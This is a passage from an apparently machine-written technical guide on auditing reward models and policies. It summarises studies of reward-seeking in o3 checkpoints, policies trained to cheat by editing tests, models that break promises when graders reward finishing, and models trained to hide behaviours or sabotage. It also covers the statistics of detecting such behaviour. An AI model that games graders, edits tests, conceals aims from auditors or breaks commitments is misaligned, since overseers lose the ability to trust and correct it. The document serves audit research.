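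All five biases came from the synthetic documents, so success on them could also mean that the policy produces whatever odd behaviour the documents described, whether or not reward models are said to like it. A further experiment used new preferences, such as a liking for bullet points, which the policy read about in news articles in the prompt. The articles attributed the preference either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. A policy that pursues what reward models favour should respond more strongly when the articles attribute the preference to a reward model.

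In the original model, built on Anthropic's Haiku, the difference between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama replication it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The evidence therefore supports the broad description better for the original than for the replication. For the Llama version, it supports little more than "does what its training documents said reward models favour".

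The policy's internal activations offer some support for a single mechanism. One sparse autoencoder feature was active when the policy exploited several quite different biases, including citing countries' populations and encouraging people to vote. It was also active when the policy read the synthetic documents. But before this training, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. The researchers don't report switching the feature off to see whether the biases disappear, so it may accompany the behaviour without causing it.

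Asking the policy to explain its behavior was useful only before the third stage, when it attributed its decimal places and film recommendations to biases in reward models. Afterwards, it described them as helpful touches. The rate at which it admitted exploiting the biases under automated questioning fell almost to zero, although it still exploited them about as often as before.

### Giving a policy beliefs about its grader

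Researchers deliberately taught the policy in the auditing game its aim. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for a similar aim in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in one training run, which used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They define reward-seeking as the extent to which a policy's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

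To change those beliefs, they trained copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. The documents describe what a grader prefers but never show an AI system acting on that preference, because the policy could simply imitate the behavior.

Teaching a policy one belief isn't enough to show what it pursues. If a policy learns that the grader likes list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and starts to write more of them, it may be pursuing reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers call this inference belief transfer. They saw it in a policy trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that an invented EU law required list comprehensions, the policy reasoned that the leadership would want to comply.

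They therefore taught two copies opposite beliefs. In one, the grader prefers feature f and another party, such as users, prefers the alternative. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the other party prefers f)

A policy that writes comprehensions 60% of the time out of habit would have a gap of 60 − 60 = 0. A policy that follows users might write them 30% of the time when the grader prefers them and 80% when users do, for a gap of 30 − 80 = −50 points. If those two rates were swapped, the gap would be +50 points, which indicates reward-seeking.

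The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results for three choices of coding style on 14 kinds of task. It compares the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented EU law. The average gap in the grader's favour grew against all three between the earliest and latest versions of o3, and the estimated probability of an increase was 1.000 in each case. Gaps between the other parties changed much less.

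The gap between grader and users didn't grow uniformly across tasks. On coding problems that included an ethical dilemma, the probability that it had grown was only 0.171.

Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. To finish a task, the policy had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain tool and then use it anyway. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reversed this.

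| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An auditor who had seen only the late version with a grader that rewards honesty might have concluded that it keeps its promises.

### What the o3 results rule out

A fixed list of habits can't explain these gaps, because both copies started with the same habits. A consistent preference for whatever OpenAI's leadership wants can't explain them either, because the late version moved the other way. A general increase in o3's responsiveness to every authority alike also can't explain the growing gap, because the gaps between other parties would then have grown about as much.

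Evidence from two other policies suggests that the method detects more than narrow tricks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained both on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For the policy based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without the training. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so if the cheating were only a habit, unrelated to beliefs about graders, it wouldn't predict a change in coding style.

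The results don't show why a policy follows the grader. It may treat reward as an end in itself, or seek reward to avoid being modified or to gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least roughly as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks. A policy with one of these motivations could show the same gap.

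It is also unclear how often o3 knowingly chose the grader over the other party. When the versions wrote code, their reasoning sometimes mentioned the grader's preference but almost never anyone else's, although they usually recalled both when asked directly. A policy that recalls only one preference may follow it because it believes this serves the user. In that case, the contrast wouldn't have removed belief transfer.

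Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only samples whose reasoning correctly recalled a preference, and the grader gap still grew. But a sample qualified even if it recalled only one party's preference, and on each of the ten tasks added for o3, at most 1.1% of the early version's samples qualified. One printed transcript gives clearer evidence. The late version recalls that the leadership treats broken commitments as a serious failure, then makes the promise and breaks it. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is. It would be more informative to count the samples that recall both preferences and record which one the policy then follows.

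A policy's focus on the grader could itself be a sign of reward-seeking. Policies trained to please a particular party also recalled that party's preferences best.

### Whether instilling a belief changes the policy

Training on documents produces a new policy, but the conclusions are about the original. The method assumes the documents change only the intended beliefs, and the honesty experiment suggests they changed more than that. Before training on any documents, the early version broke its promise far more often than it did afterwards in either condition, even the one where the grader rewards finishing the task. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. An effect that is equal in both copies cancels out of the difference between their promise-breaking rates, so that difference is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

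The documents can also weaken the aim the method is supposed to measure. The researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a separate loyalty test, these policies sided with their intended party in 67–72% of cases before reading the documents and 37–46% afterwards. They still favoured that party about three times as often as either alternative.

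The same three policies provided a test with known answers. On short Python tasks, the grader gap and its equivalents for the other parties identified the right party every time. But on three other kinds of coding task, the policy trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and training had moved the gap towards users on all four kinds of task. So the method detected the direction of the change even where it misidentified the policy's aim. This is a reason to trust the trend across versions of o3 more than the size or sign of the gap in any one version.

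Even the trend could mislead if later versions respond differently to the same documents. For example, a document saying that a grader cares about quotation marks might become more plausible to later versions than one saying that company leaders do. When the researchers asked early and late versions to rate how realistic the documents seemed, the ratings fell slightly for every party, with no sign of a growing advantage for the grader. The researchers consider this weak evidence, because a rating given on request may not reflect what the policy learns in training. They also didn't compare the policies before and after document training on a broad range of unrelated prompts, which could have revealed other side effects.

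Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take far fewer resources, but it gave a different result. Both the early and late versions of o3 leaned towards the grader, but the gap didn't grow from the early version to the late one, and on many comparisons it shrank. The researchers' explanation is that a policy can recognise an explicit conflict in the prompt as a test and respond to what the tester seems to want. They found some transcripts in which this happened. By contrast, a search of about 80,000 samples from policies trained on documents found only one in which the policy raised the possibility that the information was a trick.

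These are good reasons to prefer the documents, although doubts may not show up in a policy's output. The late version was also less responsive to prompt instructions in general, which could shrink its gap for reasons unrelated to reward. But the researchers also reject the prompt results for conflicting with the expectation that reward-seeking grows during training. Both methods are meant to test that expectation, so it can't be used to choose between them.

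## Finding why runs disagree and testing the rival explanations

An auditor who repeats an explanation method may get conflicting results, as the researchers did with o3. Four steps help to find the reason and to test the explanations that remain:

1. Repeat the method, changing one thing at a time, to find out where the differences come from.
2. Turn each explanation into predictions and count how often the predictions agree.
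3. Sort the disagreements, because many of them don't involve rival explanations.
4. Build inputs on which the remaining rivals predict different scores.

### Changing one thing at a time

The auditor first repeats the whole method several times with only the seed changed. Agreement among these runs is the baseline. In each later set of runs, the auditor changes only one other component.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a large drop in agreement suggests |
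|---|---|---|
| Data sample | The whole method | The explanation depends on a few of the pairs |
| Discoverer | Data, annotator and executor | Language models propose different principles from the same data |
| Annotator | Principles and executor | Language models read the principles differently |
| Executor | Principles and votes | The principles leave open how to combine the votes |
| Reward-model checkpoint | Prompts, responses and the whole method | The explanation describes one trained network rather than the preference data |

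Suppose that runs with different seeds make the same prediction for 85% of pairs, runs on new data samples agree with the original runs on 84%, and runs with a new discoverer agree with them on 70%. Changing the data sample then adds almost no disagreement beyond what changing the seed produces, but changing the discoverer adds much more. About half of the 30% disagreement after changing the discoverer would probably have occurred anyway, because runs with different seeds already disagree on 15% of pairs.

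To change only the annotator or the executor, the auditor has to save the principles and votes from the original run. Otherwise the discoverer will propose new principles, and two things will change at once.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used a similar design to study ordinary data analysis. AI agents carried out 4,946 analyses of three datasets. For each dataset, the researchers fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and varied the language model and the instructions. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses as unsound. Among the rest, estimates for a question about television news and political views ranged from negative to positive.

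Agents urged to look for supporting results found support more often than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Just calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. An auditor should therefore also vary the discoverer's prompt, especially if it asks for a particular kind of principle, such as harmful ones.

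Bertran and colleagues also tried fixing choices instead of changing them. When they gave the agents the documented method of one human research team, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. An auditor can likewise fix a suspect component, such as the wording of the principles. If most of the disagreement disappears, the wording probably caused it.

High agreement between repeated runs doesn't make an explanation correct. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three chatbots a table of gene measurements and asked each one ten times for the 20 strongest results among borderline cases. ChatGPT returned the same list every time, but its overlap with the correct list was only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Results also varied with the wording of the prompt. Two prompts with slightly different emphasis, one on statistical significance and the other on the size of the effect,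 produced lists that overlapped by 0.74 for ChatGPT and 0.08 for Gemini. Some of that change may have been reasonable, since the prompts stressed different criteria.

The number of runs also matters more than the number of pairs scored in each. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a small experiment that compared two ways of choosing training prompts. Across three training seeds, the differences in score were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. Each trained model answered 120 test prompts, but all of a model's answers share the quirks of its training, so the experiment has three independent results rather than 360. Likewise, an auditor who compares two discoverers using one run of each can't tell whether a difference comes from the discoverers or from variation between runs, even with thousands of pairs.

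Changing one thing at a time can miss effects that need two changes. For example, a new discoverer might write vaguer principles, which the old annotator happens to read as intended but a new annotator doesn't. The results would then change much only if both were replaced. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found something similar in AI-run data analyses, where no single choice fully separated positive results from negative ones. A few combinations are worth trying, starting with the discoverer and the annotator.

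The list of components may also be incomplete. In *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of 1,120 analysis choices recovered from agents' work fell outside the researchers' prepared categories. Reading a few complete records of runs that disagree may reveal a choice that nobody thought to vary.

### Comparing predictions instead of wording

Because wording is a poor guide to whether two explanations agree, the auditor uses each one to predict a winner for every pair and calculates

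agreement = pairs with the same predicted winner / pairs on which both explanations make a prediction

The auditor should also report how many pairs this leaves out, because two explanations could agree perfectly on the few pairs they both cover and still describe different parts of the data.

This calculation needs a rule for deciding which response has more of a property. A program can count words or list items, but an annotator has to judge which response is more helpful, and may answer differently when shown the same pair again.

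The auditor measures agreement first on ordinary pairs and then on shifted inputs, which differ from the original data in ways that matter for training. The policy's own responses are a good source of shifted inputs. Eisenstein and colleagues paused training every 2,000 steps, sampled five responses to each test prompt, and compared how different reward models ranked them. An auditor could rank the same responses using two explanations and check whether the rankings agree less as the policy changes. Shifted inputs can also come from other topics, other languages and unrelated models.

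In the length-and-lists example, someone who tested only ordinary pairs could mistake the list explanation for a slightly noisy paraphrase of the length explanation. The conflict between the two becomes obvious only on shifted inputs.

### Sorting the disagreements

Two runs can return different explanations for several reasons, and each has its own test.

| Relationship | Example | Test | Expected result |
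|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | One principle, with different votes on each run | Repeat the votes on the disputed pairs | The disputes move to other pairs |
| Paraphrase | "Prefers longer" and "penalises brevity" | Compare predictions on ordinary and shifted inputs | They agree about as often as repeated runs of one explanation |
| Partial descriptions, both true | "Rewards bold text" and "penalises emojis" | Change each property while holding the other fixed | Both changes affect the score |
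| General and special case | "Rewards invented detail" and "rewards quotations" | Add invented detail without a quotation | The score still rises |
| Rivals | "Prefers longer" and "prefers lists" | Set the two properties against each other | At least one explanation predicts badly |

It makes sense to check for noise first, since noise can look like any of the other explanations. Clifford and colleagues suggest having a person review the pairs that runs still disagree on and revise the principles. If the predicted winner changes with the annotator or the executor, the principles may be too vague for that pair or may not settle a conflict.

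Partial descriptions often differ in scope. The Skywork reward model, for example, favoured lists on how-to requests but not on a broad mixture of prompts. Splitting the results by type of prompt will reveal such cases. When two partial descriptions concern different properties, an explanation that combines them should predict new pairs better than either does alone.

The test for a special case can have three results. If a false date raises the score as much as an invented quotation does, the auditor can report the general explanation. If only the quotation raises it, the general explanation is too broad. If both raise it but the quotation raises it more, invented detail earns a reward and invented quotations earn a larger one, so neither original explanation is complete.

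Sometimes an auditor can tell whether two explanations are rivals only by testing them. For example, "prefers longer" and "prefers lists" would both be partly true if the reward model rewarded both length and lists. Before the test, the auditor knows only that each explanation fits by itself.

### How many pairs a test needs

In the example, only 10 of the 100 pairs set length against lists, and the longer response won five of them. The standard error of that share is

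√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.16

so the 95% range runs from about 19% to 81%. The result is compatible with a strong preference for length, a strong preference for lists, or none.

Suppose the longer response would really win 70% of such pairs. To distinguish this from an even split, the auditor can choose a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). The standard normal values for those choices are 1.96 and 0.84. The number of pairs required is

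n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]²

n = [(0.98 + 0.385) / 0.2]² ≈ 46.6

which rounds up to 47. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation asks for a pair or two more. Since only one ordinary pair in ten sets length against lists, the auditor would need some 470 ordinary pairs. Smaller differences are much more expensive.

| True split | Informative pairs needed | Ordinary pairs needed |
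|---|---|---|
| 80:20 | 20 | 200 |
| 70:30 | 47 | 470 |
| 60:40 | 194 | 1,940 |

The auditor can avoid most of this work by writing the informative pairs directly, so that human annotators need to label only 47 pairs instead of 470. Scoring pairs with a frozen reward model takes little compute, but the auditor still needs many different prompts because a property's effect varies from prompt to prompt.

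More ordinary data may not settle the question. For example, in *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 French votes from Compar:IA, a public site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. They estimated how a response's odds of winning changed with a one-standard-deviation difference in the number of list items, always controlling for which chatbot wrote it.

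| Other properties in the analysis | Change in odds associated with lists |
|---|---|
| None | +16.8% |
| Bold text, headers, emojis and code | +6.6% |
| Those four, plus length and language | +1.7%, not statistically significant |

An analysis of lists alone would show a clear preference for them, but most of it disappears when the analysis includes properties that tend to accompany lists. The answer depends on which other properties the analyst measured, and more votes wouldn't change that. Random error is a smaller problem, since the 95% range around the middle figure is only 4.5% to 9.0%. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that the data can't cleanly separate features that usually appear together. They add that length may partly reflect completeness, so removing its influence could remove some real quality.

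Informative pairs may be scarce in other datasets too. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compared the predictions of five preference models on 37,614 pairs. The variance of the five predicted probabilities exceeded 0.02 (a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points) on only 8.93% of the pairs. The models were also wrong more often where they disagreed. The study tested trained models rather than written explanations, but most pairs that an auditor draws at random will probably also fail to distinguish between the candidate explanations.

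### Four versions of each response

Setting a long plain response against a short list only reveals which property counts for more. To find out how they combine, the auditor writes four versions of each response, covering every combination of short or long and plain or listed. Suppose a frozen reward model gives them these average scores over 100 prompts:

| | No list | List |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 1.4 |
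| Long | 1.2 | 2.6 |

If only length mattered, the two scores in each row would be equal. If only lists mattered, the two scores in each column would be equal. If each property added a fixed amount, the long response with a list would score 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.6. It actually scores 2.6. The extra point is the interaction, which the auditor can also calculate as the effect of a list in long responses minus its effect in short ones:

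interaction = (2.6 − 1.2) − (1.4 − 1.0) = 1.0

A good description would therefore be "a list adds 0.4 points to a short response and 1.4 to a long one". The test with conflicting pairs would have compared scores of 1.4 and 1.2, which would have made the two properties look about equally important. It would have missed the combination, which earns most of the reward.

To check whether the interaction could be due to chance, the auditor calculates it separately for each prompt. If the 100 values have a standard deviation of 4, the standard error of their average is 4/√100 = 0.4, and the 95% range for the interaction is about 0.2 to 1.8. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect of a list takes four times as many prompts if the four scores vary independently and by the same amount, because the interaction's standard error is then twice as large for the same number of prompts.

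People can compare the versions in pairs instead of scoring them, but the auditor then needs to know how often each version wins, because the ranking alone may not show whether there is an interaction. From lowest to highest score, the versions are short plain, long plain, short list and long list. Scores of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, with no interaction, would give the same order. But under the usual training formula, the long list beats the short list 77% of the time if their scores are 2.6 and 1.4, and only 55% if they are 1.6 and 1.4.

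The French votes offer a rough comparison. Zilinskas and colleagues tested all ten pairs of five formatting features and found no reliable interaction after correcting for the number of tests. Length wasn't one of the five features, so this doesn't rule out an interaction between length and lists.

The versions also have to differ only in the intended features. For the list versions, the auditor can put the same sentences into bullet points, which barely changes the word count. Lengthening a response is harder, because the extra text could add facts or repeat old ones. If "prefers detail" is another candidate explanation, each prompt needs long responses of both kinds.

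*Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) tested which ways of writing a claim preserve its degree of certainty when a language model compresses its memory. The original comparison had too few versions to separate the effects of labels, layout and length, which all changed together, and an early draft attributed the whole effect to the labels. Separating the three properties took six versions of each text. The overall effect was almost the same in Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models, but nearly all of its components differed. Two reward models could likewise give the same advantage to long lists for different reasons.

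The same design can test an annotator. A language model that usually picks the first response might favour the first position or the letter A. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) varies the position and the letter separately without changing the responses. Some of its other tests add a note saying, for example, that 80% of previous readers preferred a response. These include a control with an unspecified cue, which measures the effect of the added format alone. An auditor who tests quotations could similarly add an ordinary sentence of the same length to another copy of each response.

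### Choosing tests by disagreement

An auditor comparing two explanations can easily think of an informative pair, but one comparing 20 needs a systematic way to choose. Research on automated science uses an old idea called query by committee, in which several models that fit the existing data predict the results of possible experiments, and the researcher runs the experiment on which their predictions differ most.

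*Controversial stimuli* (2019) explains that when two image classifiers label an image differently, a person's label must count against at least one of them. Ordinary images often cause too little disagreement to be useful. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six neural networks as models of how people judge the similarity of faces. Pairs of faces chosen to make the networks disagree identified a single best network, while random pairs and systematically varied pairs did not.

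Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, repeat the process automatically. Their system studies an artificial agent that keeps choosing between options and learns from the rewards. An experiment is a schedule of which options will pay out on each turn. In every cycle, the system does the following:

1. Train many small networks to imitate the agent's recorded choices, and keep a varied group that fits well.
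2. Search for a reward schedule on which the networks in that group would behave most differently.
3. Run the agent on that schedule, and add its choices to the data.

The search maximizes this score:

disagreement = average over i and j of (ℓᵢᵢ − ℓᵢⱼ)

Here i and j are two different networks, and ℓᵢⱼ is the average log-probability that network j assigns to behaviour simulated by network i. The score is high when each network assigns high probability to its own behaviour and low probability to the others'.

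An auditor can calculate the same score for a preference pair. Suppose the length explanation gives the longer response an 80% chance of winning, and the list explanation gives the response with the list an 80% chance. When one response has both properties, the explanations make identical predictions, and the score is 0. When the properties conflict, the explanations give the longer response 80% and 20%, and the score is

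0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.83

A third explanation, that both properties count equally, gives the longer response a 50% chance of being preferred. The score for separating this from the length explanation is only about 0.21, so each pair is about a quarter as informative.

After 100 experiments, ATLAS had found the correct structure of the agent in all eight runs, for both kinds of agent tested. Random selection needed 1,000 experiments to do as well. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) had language models propose the hypotheses, which is closer to what an auditor does. On a set of invented physical laws, a standard equation-fitting program without experiment selection matched the numbers in 74.5% of cases but found the right form of law in only 24.1%. The paper's system matched the numbers in 81.5% and found the right form in 67.6%. The standard program's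 large gap between matching the numbers and finding the right form is another sign of how often a wrong explanation can fit.

These results probably overstate what an auditor would gain. The agents in ATLAS and the laws in LLM-AutoSciLab were simulated, and the laws' outputs had no noise. The systems could also calculate each hypothesis's predictions exactly, whereas an auditor with a written principle usually depends on an annotator to apply it. The basic method should still work: the auditor can score a large pool of real responses, pick the pairs on which the explanations disagree most, and have a language model write more if there are too few. For a policy rather than a reward model, the auditor may have to change what the policy believes to tell the explanations apart, as with the documents about o3's grader.

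Choosing response pairs only by disagreement between candidate explanations has a serious weakness, because all the candidates may leave out the same feature. Suppose a reward model scores bold text higher, but the auditor's candidates mention only length and lists. Two short responses without lists that differ only in bold text would expose the omission, but all the candidates predict a tie, so the search never selects that pair.

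In *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on 400 simulated systems, with a limit of 32 experiments each. Choosing experiments by disagreement between candidates recovered the right mechanism in 57.75% of cases, compared with 47% for experiments spread evenly over the possibilities. Their method also tests whether any theory in the current class can explain all the results together, and proposes a new mechanism if none can. It recovered the right mechanism in 89.5% of cases. When the true mechanism was one the method could not propose, it reported this in 88% of cases and wrongly supported a theory in 5.5%.

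Éltető and colleagues also cite studies in which random experiments did better than deliberately chosen ones because the candidate models were wrong. An auditor should therefore reserve part of the budget for varied or randomly chosen responses. If every explanation predicts the rewards for those responses badly, the auditor needs new explanations rather than more tests of the old ones.

Accuracy on specially chosen pairs is useful only for comparing explanations. When two explanations predict opposite winners on every pair, their accuracies must add up to 100%. An explanation that is right on 60% of such pairs beats its rival, but that accuracy is little evidence of how well it would predict ordinary labels.

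### Obstacles to a clean test

Some properties are impossible or nearly impossible to separate. The French study measured vocabulary partly by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. This ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, because words repeat, so Zilinskas and colleagues warn against treating it as a sign of variety. They also calculated it over 50 words at a time, which makes it much less dependent on length. A better measure can sometimes make a test possible. If no possible response could separate two properties, the explanations based on them are paraphrases of each other.

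Edits can also change things the auditor didn't intend. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o corrected spelling mistakes even when told to change nothing else. They tested this with film reviews, adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. Starting with a vowel should have no effect on the reward. These are the scores for one review:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
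|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The researchers propose comparing the two rewrites instead. Both have corrected spelling, so the difference is zero, which is the right answer. Across all the reviews, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from one rewrite got steadily worse.

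This correction assumes that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the edit and don't interact with the property under test. Correcting typos meets the first assumption, but a rewriter violates it if it adds facts whenever it lengthens a response and removes them whenever it shortens one. Rewriting twice wouldn't fix that problem. As with attributions, adding a property can have quite a different effect from removing it, as Reber and colleagues note.

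Rewriting twice makes the texts less like real responses, because a language model has written both. Reber and colleagues suggest reversing an edit to see whether the original scores return. When they did this with sentiment on HH-RLHF responses, ArmoRM's scores didn't return to their original distribution. An auditor can also look for unedited pairs that happen to differ in the same way. If the effect appears only in edited text, the explanation may describe the reward model's reaction to the rewriter's style.

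Finally, the people or models who judge a property may not understand it as the auditor does. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) asked people how well the responses they had chosen performed on qualities such as factuality, then compared their answers with measurable features of the text. Informational density, the feature intended to represent factuality, had almost no association with perceived factuality. Length had the strongest correlation of the features tested, at 0.16. This correlation is weak, and longer answers may sometimes contain more facts. Still, if annotators judge factuality partly by length, a test of "prefers factual answers" against "prefers longer answers" will not support either explanation over the other. To check for this, the auditor could give annotators responses of the same length with different, known numbers of errors and see whether their ratings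 follow the errors.

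## What an auditor can conclude and report

An audit rarely rules out all but one explanation. The auditor usually has some findings that held up under testing, a few rival explanations that the tests couldn't separate, and no direct way to see what every run missed. The same evidence can fully support one claim in a report and barely support another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that isn't enough |
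|---|---|---|
| "The model rewards X on these prompts" | One finding that holds up on new prompts | Many runs that propose X without measuring it |
| "X is the main reason for the scores" | Tests that exclude the rivals | A good fit |
| "There is no bias of kind Z" | A search known to find most biases of that kind | Several clean runs that share a proposer |
| "The annotators meant X" | Evidence from the annotators themselves | Accurate prediction of their labels |

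### Findings that only one run reports

Suppose one run in ten produces the hypothesis that a reward model favours invented quotations, and the effect then appears on 200 new prompts with several rewriters. The other nine runs aren't evidence against the finding, because they didn't measure the effect.

Automated auditors often overlook real problems. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a language model check short programs for bugs. In a single reading, the model flagged an average of 10.7% of the 110 programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes an AI-written version of grep, a text-search tool, that lacked a documented option. Four rounds of auditing and two sets of tests missed the omission before a later round caught it.

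Some audit rounds in that study also reported problems that didn't exist, so a finding from only one round needs to be tested separately on new prompts. If a search measures 320 attributes that have no effect, about 16 will still pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. Retesting those 16 on new prompts would leave about one.

### Main reasons and annotators' intentions

An auditor who writes that X is the main reason for a score is comparing X with everything else that affects the score, including properties nobody has thought of. The auditor can more safely write that X had a larger effect than the four alternatives tested. Even this depends on how much the auditor changed each property, since there is no obvious way to decide, for example, how many extra words are equivalent to adding one list.

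The report should also state how much of the variation in scores the explanation leaves unaccounted for. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues point out in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) that simple models often match complex ones on noisy data, but that a simple approximation of one fixed model usually loses accuracy. A short explanation might therefore predict human labels about as well as anything can and still reproduce a frozen reward model's scores badly. For example, length could be the largest known influence on score gaps but explain only 20% of their variation.

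Good fit is also not evidence of what annotators intended, since a principle may only correlate with the property they cared about. To support a claim about intentions, an auditor could collect annotators' written reasons and check them against the same people's choices between edited pairs.

### Claims that a bias is absent

An auditor can most easily support a claim that an effect is absent when the claim is about one named property on specified prompts. For example, Wang and colleagues' measurements on a broad mixture of prompts make it unlikely that lists raise the score by more than about 0.16 points on average across that mixture.

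The auditor can count a policy's bad outputs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains that if n independent trials produce no harmful outputs, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/n. With 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%. This limit applies only to prompts like those in the test.

A single clean run is weak evidence that a problem is absent. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, repeatedly gave AI agents tasks that involved changing business databases. In the main development set, 13 combinations of model and task sometimes caused damage, and a single run of one of these was clean 80% of the time on average. If a task causes damage in 20% of runs, five runs will all be clean about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A frozen reward model's scores don't vary between runs, but the results of a search for its biases do vary.

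A claim such as "this model has no biases about tone" is broader, since it covers properties that no run has proposed. To support it, the auditor needs to know the search's recall, which is the share of real tone biases it finds. The auditor can estimate recall by planting known biases, as in the tests of whether a proposer could name attributes given an artificial bonus. Kaur calls a test on a model with a known problem a positive control, and adds that the auditor also needs the rate of false alarms.

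Suppose a search finds 14 of 20 planted tone biases, tested one at a time, and reports a tone bias in 10% of models that have none. The search then has a 30% chance of reporting no bias if there is one and a 90% chance if there isn't. A clean result therefore divides the odds of a bias by three, so an auditor who started at even odds should still put the chance of a bias at 25%.

More clean runs help only if the runs miss different biases. If their misses are independent, the chance that three runs all miss a bias is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If every run misses the same six planted biases, the chance stays at 30%. Repeating the search on the planted biases would show which case is closer to the truth.

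Agreement between similar runs can be misleading. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An investigator agent examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. One model subtly opposed AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent never identified this behaviour through ordinary conversation alone, but did so in 88% of runs when it also had a tool that describes a model's internal activations in words. An auditor who saw only the conversation runs would have had 16 reports that agreed with each other and were all wrong.

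In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign controls. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither control. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the same audit might miss a model that hides its aims. Two controls are also too few to show much about false alarms, because an auditor who wrongly flags half of all benign models would clear both a quarter of the time.

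A supposedly clean control item may contain real defects. When Dong read the flags on control items in studies of scientific results and data, some pointed to real defects that had been introduced by accident when the items were built. Counting those flags as false alarms would have made the auditor look less reliable than it was.

### Combining the findings of several runs

An auditor can report the findings that appear in at least one run (the union), in most runs (the majority), or in every run (the intersection). Suppose each of three independent runs has a 50% chance of reporting a given real bias and a 10% chance of reporting a given false one.

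| Rule | Chance of reporting a real bias | Chance of reporting a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Union | 87.5% | 27.1% |
| Majority | 50% | 2.8% |
| Intersection | 12.5% | 0.1% |

The union includes more false findings, and the intersection discards most of the real ones. The majority looks like a good compromise here, but it depends on each run having high recall. If each run had only a 10.7% chance of finding a real bias, a majority of three runs would find it about 3% of the time.

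In Dong's experiment, the union of eight readings flagged 30.0% of the defective programs, compared with 10.7% for one reading, but it also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of flagging each defective program, eight would have flagged 1 − 0.893⁸, or about 60%. The shortfall suggests that repeated readings tend to catch and miss the same bugs.

Pooling 20 readings by models from three families raised recall to 48.2% but also flagged 36.0% of correct programs. All 20 readings missed the other 57 defective programs. Some of these misses may not be the auditors' fault, because two model raters judged that in 44 of the 57 cases, the written specification didn't settle what the hidden test required.

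Different tools can find different problems. In AuditBench, the agent used ordinary conversation to identify a planted behaviour about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a tendency to defer to users in 17 of 64. When it was also given transcripts from Petri, a tool that conducts its own probing conversations, it identified the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. Adding these transcripts slightly lowered the overall success rate, but combining the two sets of runs would cover both behaviours better than either set alone.

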